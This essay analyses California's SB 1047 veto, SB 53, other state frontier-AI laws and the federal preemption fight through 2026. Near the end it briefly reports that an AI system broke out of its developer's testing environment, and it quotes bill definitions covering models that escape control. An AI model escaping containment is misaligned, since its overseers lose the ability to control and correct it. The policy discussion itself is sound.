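California's legislature was the first in the United States to pass a bill against catastrophic risk from AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who ran for Congress in 2026, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, but a year later he signed a weaker bill by Wiener.

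The bill grew out of the warnings of 2023. One of its three sponsors (in Sacramento, outside groups that promote a bill and often help to write it) was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites both the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction as reasons to regulate soon. Arguments about catastrophic risk therefore did start this fight, although much of it was about liability and the cost of doing business.

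### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed its main duties on companies that trained a "covered model". A new model would have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A legislative committee estimated that 10^26 was about ten times what any existing model had needed. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only legislators could have changed the cost threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

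The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The bill didn't specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties", and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

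Before training a model, a developer covered by SB 1047 would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill barred retaliation against employees who took their concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if their employer had broken no law.

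Two hypothetical models show how the threshold worked. Suppose computing costs $1.20 per 10^18 operations. A company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations spends $132 million, meets both conditions and has all the duties above. A competitor that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations spends $108 million but does not meet the first condition, so it has none of those duties, even if its model is equally dangerous. If the price later fell to 80 cents per 10^18 operations, a new model trained with as many operations as the first would cost $88 million, and the bill would not cover it.

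The attorney general could sue the first company, but could seek the main civil penalty only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation ($13.2 million here) and 30 percent for a later one ($39.6 million). The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an order to stop. Another firm that spent $6 million adapting the model would not become a developer with its own duties, but the first company's safety plan had to address the possibility that others would modify the model into something dangerous.

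### What changed in August

These terms were milder than Wiener's original ones. On 15 August 2024, as the bill left its last Assembly committee, he accepted a package of amendments. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* traces some of them to Anthropic. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes from the viewpoint of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill.

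Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency. He enlarged the bill's supervisory board from five members to nine. He removed the threat of perjury charges for false certifications and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", which brought the bill into line with ordinary negligence law. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would be exempt.

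Some believed these changes weakened the bill while improving its chances, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes them as significant concessions to the industry. But some of the changes made the bill stricter. Developers would now have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with redactions, and auditors would face binding rules. Under the final text, audits would also begin in 2026, two years earlier than the committee had proposed in June.

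The June version required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and forbade anticompetitive treatment of customers. A later version dropped this rule, which was unrelated to catastrophe. Calvin writes that startups and larger companies had both warned that the rule could have unintended consequences. It was the bill's most direct rule about market power, and its removal seems to have drawn little public argument.

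### The coalitions

AI companies disagreed about the bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes resistance in Silicon Valley. OpenAI was part of that resistance and argued that the federal government should regulate instead. Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk of xAI supported it. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including some who worked for firms that opposed it.

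Scientists were also divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had just founded an AI company, spoke against it, partly because they feared it would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify.

Business groups provided most of the organized opposition. In August the state's chamber of commerce and its allies urged legislators to vote no in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024). Their strongest argument was that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's actions. They compared it to making the builder of a well-made engine liable for any dangerous vehicle that somebody later put it in. The comparison exaggerates, because the amended bill covered only harm that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled, and it required reasonable care, not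 a guarantee. But the worry about open models had merit, because a company that gives its model away can't monitor or recall it, and nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable care in that position.

Some of the opposition was much less careful. The startup investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings explains that this was misleading because perjury, the crime at issue, requires a person to willfully state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill even more vocally. *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, compared the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms he had in mind, such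 as shutting down the electric grid, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier.

The bill's supporters were more varied than the signers of the pause letter. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, that she wanted to hold "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in support. *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), a news article on their letters, says the bill cut across the usual partisan lines.

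SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had an economic interest in AI, which it pursued through two other bills on digital copies of performers. Newsom signed both. Celebrities who wrote to him about SB 1047, many of them union members, thanked him for those laws but said that this bill was "not about protecting artists", as The Verge Today quotes them. "It's about protecting everyone," they wrote. Critics of risk language would recognize this appeal to a common humanity, but here it did not keep the union from organizing around its own interests, and it brought a labor union into a dispute about weapons and cyberattacks.

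Eight of California's Democrats in the House, led by Zoe Lofgren, joined the bill's opponents and asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, who represents the same city as Wiener, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which CalChamber quoted in its alert. Senior Democrats were thus campaigning publicly against a bill by a state senator from their own party, and the decision to sign or veto it rested with a Democratic governor.

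### The votes

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The margins were smaller after the summer's campaign. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. These figures come from the legislature's history of the bill, as copied in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's press release and JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) give the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, which was the count on the day.

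Wiener's office called the vote bipartisan, though only two of the 48 members who voted yes, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. All four of the bill's authors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. The other 15 Republicans voted no or did not vote, as did 16 Democrats, about a quarter of the party's members in the Assembly. Members in Sacramento often abstain to oppose a colleague's bill quietly, so some of those who did not vote may have opposed it. The legislature divided more along party lines than the wider coalitions did, but Republicans were too few to block the bill, and the disagreement that decided its fate was among Democrats.

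Most of the argument took place outside the legislature, in letters, opinion articles and social media posts. The hearing record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* shows 55 and 42 minutes of discussion in two Assembly committees, 15 minutes on the Assembly floor and 2 minutes for the final Senate vote.

### Polls that measured their own wording

Each side said the public agreed with it. In Wiener's press release, Nathan Calvin claimed the support of "the vast majority of Californians". Such claims rested on surveys that interested groups had paid for, and the survey results depended heavily on the questions asked.

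The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians three times that summer. Support rose from 59 percent in July to 70 percent in late August, when 13 percent were opposed. The August question described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It did not mention any costs or objections. In a survey that the Center for AI Safety commissioned from David Binder Research, 77 percent favored requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks.

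The California Chamber of Commerce paid for a poll that had the opposite result, with 28 percent in favor of the bill and 46 percent against. Respondents first read that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI models. They also read that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that firms might leave California and take jobs with them. The wording about fines was misleading as well as one-sided, because a startup whose model cost less than $100 million to train would have had no duties as a developer of a new model.

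The think tank's question was closer to the text of the bill, so its results deserve more weight. Still, few respondents could have known much about SB 1047 before the pollster described it. The polls show that Californians liked the idea of safety tests and disliked the idea of bureaucrats fining startups, but they aren't evidence that many voters had their own opinion of the bill that either side could cite.

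### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem or that the state had no role. His main objection was to the threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting, and that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions.

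The first of these objections implies that the state should regulate more models, and the last implies that it should regulate large ones less. The committee had already admitted that size was an imperfect guide. It thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that a model trained with a tenth as many, the European Union's threshold, might one day be dangerous. The bill would therefore have let a state agency change the threshold. Newsom also did not weigh a practical advantage of the size threshold, which was that it would have exempted almost every small company. A rule based on actual risk would have covered many of the startups whose interests the opponents claimed to defend.

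Newsom wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and pointed to work by federal and state experts. This resembles delegation in Flinders and Buller's sense, because it turned a dispute about who should carry a risk into a question that specialists could study. He also warned against curtailing innovation, and began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. CalChamber (2024) counted the veto among its "major policy wins", while Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations", according to GZERO Media. Both accurately described the outcome as a victory for one side.

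### From the experts to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state write better rules. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, invited public comments and issued its final report in June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those practices, that the state collect reports of incidents and that the law protect whistleblowers. It did not endorse any particular bill.

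Wiener built much of this into Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law has the same technical threshold as SB 1047 but requires much less.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for firms with over $500 million in annual revenue |
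| Harm in question | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish, with a duty of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent rule |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
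| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

For the imaginary company that spent $132 million on training, the maximum penalty for a first violation falls from $13.2 million under SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. The bills differ more in what counts as a violation. The company could have violated SB 1047 by releasing a model that was too dangerous, whereas it would violate SB 53 mainly by hiding or misstating what it does about danger, failing to report an incident, or not following its own published plan.

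An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits, but Wiener dropped them shortly before passage. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with federal or European arrangements. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. Two sponsors of SB 1047, Encode and the economic campaigners, also sponsored SB 53, so they evidently preferred a modest law to another veto.

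In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two further California bills on outside verification, SB 813 and AB 1405. As Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI systems, and certification would have given developers a better defense against lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that analyzed SB 1047, began as a plan to register AI auditors with the state and set standards for their conduct. Audits had been among the rules that opponents resisted in 2024, but by 2026 the largest companies could accept outside checks. One reason may be that SB 813 was originally designed to give developers some protection from liability, which they had risked facing under the regulation proposed in 2024.

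### Was the conflict settled over voters' heads?

There is a good case that experts and companies settled a conflict that the legislature had opened. After both houses passed SB 1047 by large margins, the governor vetoed it and asked academics for advice. The next law dropped the provisions that companies had disliked most, and one of the largest developers then endorsed it. On this account, specialists regained control in 2025 of a subject that had been political in 2024.

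The case is incomplete, however. The academics only advised, while elected legislators debated and voted on SB 53. SB 1047 also relied heavily on specialists. Its nine-member board would have reserved seats for experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, as well as for academics, the industry and open-source developers, but none for unions or consumer groups. Above all, the veto left safety decisions entirely to the companies, and SB 53 then placed some of those decisions under public law. If depoliticization is measured by how much elected officials may decide, California was more political on AI in 2025 than before Wiener began, though less so than it would have been had Newsom signed SB 1047.

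The range of choices under debate narrowed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 people fought over who should pay when a model causes a disaster, how large a model must be before the law applies to it, whether developers may give powerful models away, and whether a state should regulate them at all. These questions were still open, since the legislature decided them one way and the governor the other. By 2026 the argument was largely about disclosure and auditors' credentials.

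Other choices were hardly in dispute. The committee assured legislators that the bill would neither license AI nor ban models above a certain size. The state could have kept a particular model off the market, which is more than the pause campaign achieved, but no one in Sacramento proposed that the state decide whether companies should build such systems. Jobs rarely came up, except when opponents warned that companies would move them elsewhere.

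The debate over SB 1047 did not take up the bill's provision for public ownership. The bill would have started planning for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research. The state would have chosen the planning body from several groups, including labor organizations. The plan depended on money that the legislature had not yet appropriated, and SB 53 retained it. It attracted little opposition, probably because an unbuilt public cluster threatened nobody's business.

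Bareis and colleagues present the bill as an example of how alarm about extinction shapes policy, and they report the criticism that such bills divert attention from AI's present harms. Their evidence of alarmism is a phrase about models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". That phrase comes from the committee's analysis, which does discuss extinction prominently, but it isn't in the enrolled bill, which is about weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime. The charge of diversion also fits California poorly. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks, several of them about deceptive election content. Legislators evidently had time for both, and most of those other bills also left out questions about ownership and work.

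## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

SB 53 is valid only as long as federal law does not override it. Under the US Constitution, this override, called preemption, happens when federal and state law conflict or when Congress bars states from legislating on a subject. Between May 2025 and the end of 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. None of these attempts became a statute, but they drew governors, attorneys general, state legislators and children's advocates into an argument about who may regulate AI.

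### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a state requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every six months, and Congress then requires one audit a year. If the federal law sets a ceiling, the state's rule is void, and developers there need only one audit a year. If the federal law sets a floor, the state's stricter rule survives, and they need two. A neighboring state that required an audit only every two years would lose its rule either way, because a floor displaces weaker laws.

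Developers build one model for the whole country, so if federal law sets only a floor, the strictest large state's rules tend to determine how they work everywhere. Companies that want preemption therefore usually want a ceiling, which state rules can't exceed. A floor also requires someone to compare state laws with the federal one. If a state required a yearly audit by an inspector it chose but let the company keep the results secret, its law would be stricter than the federal one in one respect and laxer in another. A judge would probably have to decide which law protected the public better.

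Congress can also set an empty ceiling, which bars state rules without putting federal ones in their place. The first attempt at preemption was of this kind. If Congress forbids states to require audits and requires none itself, each developer decides whether to have one. In Hay's terms, an ordinary ceiling moves a decision from one government to another, while an empty ceiling moves it from government to private hands.

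### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. She said that it violated states' rights and that nobody could tell what AI would be able to do in ten years.

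Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a budget bill but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz of Texas therefore redrafted the moratorium so that states would lose federal broadband money if they enforced AI laws. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress opposing the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate in late June to drop the moratorium.

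Marsha Blackburn's vote mattered most. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which had recently passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an undue burden on AI, and critics argued that this condition would cancel them. Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

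The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Butler (2025) reports in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that by September Cruz was calling the idea "not at all dead". Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has opposed every version of preemption.

### Pressure without a statute

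In November 2025, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, planned to put a version of the moratorium into the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Butler writes that the legislators drafting the bill did not want the moratorium in it, the Senate showed little enthusiasm, and prominent Republican governors objected again. The bill went ahead without the moratorium.

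Trump then tried to act alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The attorney general was to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and the states that had passed them would lose access to the money left over from a $42.5 billion broadband program after networks were built. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for grounds to override state rules.

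Butler argued that most of this lacked legal authority. His best point was that Cruz had tried to pass a law imposing the same condition on the broadband money, which suggests that the administration could not impose it without legislation. Butler also doubted that the Justice Department could sue states over these laws on its own, and expected it to join companies' lawsuits instead.

The order had achieved little by the following spring. The National Law Review reported in May 2026 that the Justice Department had created its task force in January but the Commerce Department's list and both regulators' work had stalled. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the FCC's involvement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

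On 20 March the White House went back to Congress with a four-page framework for legislation. It proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalize developers when other people use their products illegally. The Associated Press reported that states would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their say over where data centers go, and control of the AI that their own agencies buy. The administration did not want a new federal regulator for AI either. The framework would therefore again block state rules on building powerful models while putting almost no federal rules in their place.

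Preemption could also override laws in Republican states. Texas had passed an AI law with bipartisan support that, among other things, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told AP that Trump's plan could void parts of the law and that having a Republican governor would probably not protect it.

In July, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the draft uses Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state law that is preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation, even if Congress never expressly said so. Courts sometimes infer preemption, for example when nobody could obey both laws at once. But a policy statement only gives an agency's reading of the law, and judges can disagree.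 The example was also outdated, because Colorado had replaced its act seven weeks earlier.

### The state laws at stake

Colorado's 2024 act addressed discrimination by AI used in important decisions such as hiring and medical care. It did not address catastrophic risk. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". This is the closest the administration's campaign has come to success, but the lawsuits may have had little to do with it. Businesses had complained about the act since 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

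New York and Illinois followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, finds that all three states' laws require developers to publish information and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and cap a developer's liability at between $1 million and $3 million.

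Connecticut's SB 5 covers AI more broadly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, testified against it in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

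In Utah, the White House stopped an AI bill before it became law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots, explain how they protected children. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it considered "unfixable". The bill died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting Republican in a state senate race in June by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but defying the White House over AI evidently did not turn most of them against him.

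### The FRONTIER Act

Earlier attempts at preemption would all have taken power from the states while adding little federal regulation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted a bill that would also regulate developers, and he spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before he found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI law, Trahan wrote that she was persuaded to join by Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Fear of a catastrophe therefore helped bring a Democrat into the negotiations, which neither the moratorium nor the executive order had done.

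Their first version, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, appeared on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies built AI, though not how people used it. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed outsiders audit them every six months. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft took "the current floor on state AI legislation" and made it a ceiling, Roll Call (2026) reported. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

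Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer, with each higher tier having all the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
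| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Retain a licensed private verifier to assess the company continuously |

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, puts about five companies in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The bill is stricter in some respects than California's SB 53. A laboratory that has earned $200 million over three years and spent $4 billion on AI would count as large under the bill, but it would escape most of SB 53's duties, which begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The federal penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that failed for 30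 days to publish its plan could owe $30 million.

The bill defines catastrophic risk with almost the same casualty and damage thresholds as SB 53. To qualify, an incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If the secretary of commerce found such a risk imminent, they could suspend a model's release, internal use, or development. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could appeal to the courts.

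Private verifiers would have a more remarkable power than the secretary's. They would assess whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. How much benefit justifies some chance of mass death is a highly political question, and the bill would have a firm hired by the developer answer it first. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and congressional auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Even so, this is the kind of delegation that Flinders and Buller described, except that the power goes to a private company instead of a public body.

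Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk in three areas: published information, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and control their own purchases. In her summary, Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets. States have already passed these laws, so a court might have to decide whether their obligations count as "new."

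The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft's preemption, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Carson, speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the changes but objected that the preemption would begin at once and never expire, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), supports his point about timing. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would have a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to retain one. If officials took the full 180 days, the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

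*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns of a worse outcome, in which a court strikes down the bill's federal duties but leaves its ban on state rules in place. This could happen because no clause ties the two together. Congress would then have accidentally created what 99 senators rejected, a ban on state rules with no federal duties to replace them. The analysis also notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protection, which leaves employees with a channel for reporting danger but no protection from being fired for using it.

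The bill attracted more sponsors but made little progress. It was referred to committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) counted eleven other or related AI bills that got through committee. Those bills may have fared slightly better, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

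### What the opponents were defending

The opponents of preemption agreed on little else, and each new proposal met some of their objections but not others. The governors and many of the state legislators were defending states' power to govern. That objection applies to any federal limit on state regulation, whatever the subject, which explains why nearly half the legislators who signed the June letter were Republicans. Officials also wanted to protect particular laws. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, warned Trahan that her plan could gut his state's consumer protections, including its privacy laws.

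Supporters of preemption found concerns about children's safety the easiest objection to address. In his December order, Trump told his aides to draft legislation that would not preempt state child-safety laws. The March framework would preserve general laws that protect children, and the FRONTIER Act exempts rules about minors. No prominent supporter of preemption now argues openly that states should not regulate chatbots for children, although the White House could still oppose a bill that includes a chapter on children, as it did in its letter to Utah.

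Artists' rights affected the fight mainly through Blackburn, the senator who defeated the moratorium. By June 2026 she was working with the White House on a package that would combine preemption with a children's online safety act, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. Her spokesperson insisted that it was not "blanket pre-emption", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. Blackburn was therefore willing to override some state laws if Congress gave enough in exchange. Her own draft bill would also make developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*.

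Catastrophic risk went from a minor issue in the 2025 preemption fight to a major one in 2026. After the March framework appeared, safety advocates urged Blackburn and other Republicans to demand protection against runaway AI agents and the mass replacement of workers. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told AP that the framework did too little about either. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, when Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, she cited the AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

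Because proposals spared state laws on children, consumers and discrimination as concessions to other groups, catastrophic risk became the main subject left to preempt. Safety advocates could gain their first binding federal rules only by giving up the state laws they had recently won, and they disagreed about whether to accept. Fiefia, for example, said at a debate on 1 December that states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Yet the core of his Utah bill dealt with those catastrophic risks, and the July version of Section 9(b) would have barred it.

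### The case for one rulebook

Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting laws. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said some states require websites to verify users' ages but limit the collection of the personal information needed to do so. He also said that states define AI products differently and that small firms are least able to keep track of the differences. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a CCIA count reported by Broadband Breakfast.

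This argument fits some laws better than others. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar, and they apply mainly to companies that can afford lawyers in every state. The conflicts Schruers described arise in children's online safety and consumer law, which affect many small firms. The July bill would have preempted the frontier laws but largely spared these others, so it would have done little about the most troublesome conflicts. The sponsors seem to have decided which laws to leave alone based on political resistance rather than compliance costs.

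CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. No independent body has checked it.

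There is also a democratic argument for a national rule, which the industry seldom stresses. When a company changes how it builds a model to satisfy California, people in Ohio get the same model. They cannot vote for California's legislators, but Congress represents both states. The sponsors of the June draft added that a national standard need not exclude the states from enforcement. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) compares the standard to the Clean Air Act and promises state attorneys general access to confidential reports and the power to enforce the federal rules. State enforcement is a fair answer to fears that an administration friendly to the industry might ignore violations, but it does not help a state that wants a rule Congress has not adopted.

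The administration's favorite argument for preemption was competition with China. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended the December order by saying that fifty sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The argument was that state rules slow American developers, the delay lets Chinese companies catch up, and Chinese dominance would be worse than any harm the rules prevent, so the country has no real choice but to stop states from regulating.

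The first step of the argument has the least support. Butler writes that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves proposing to slow frontier AI development, which makes it harder to argue that the country can't accept the delay of writing a safety report. Even if every step were true, it would follow only that the country needs one efficient rule, and a strict federal law would be as uniform as a lax one. Houchin drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same rivalry, saying that the country needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead of its adversaries.

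Part of the argument holds despite these objections. States have no foreign policy, and if regulation does affect the balance of power with China, Congress should weigh that effect. But Sacks was defending an order that no legislature had voted on. His appeal to the race with China is a good example of a tactic Flinders and Buller described, persuading the public that outside forces have left no room for choice. The people using it here wanted less regulation of AI and were not warning of extinction.

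### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new summary of her bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, the new version replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption". States could keep laws more protective than the federal one, which would override only weaker laws. The imaginary state that requires an audit every six months would keep its rule, which it would probably have lost under the July version.

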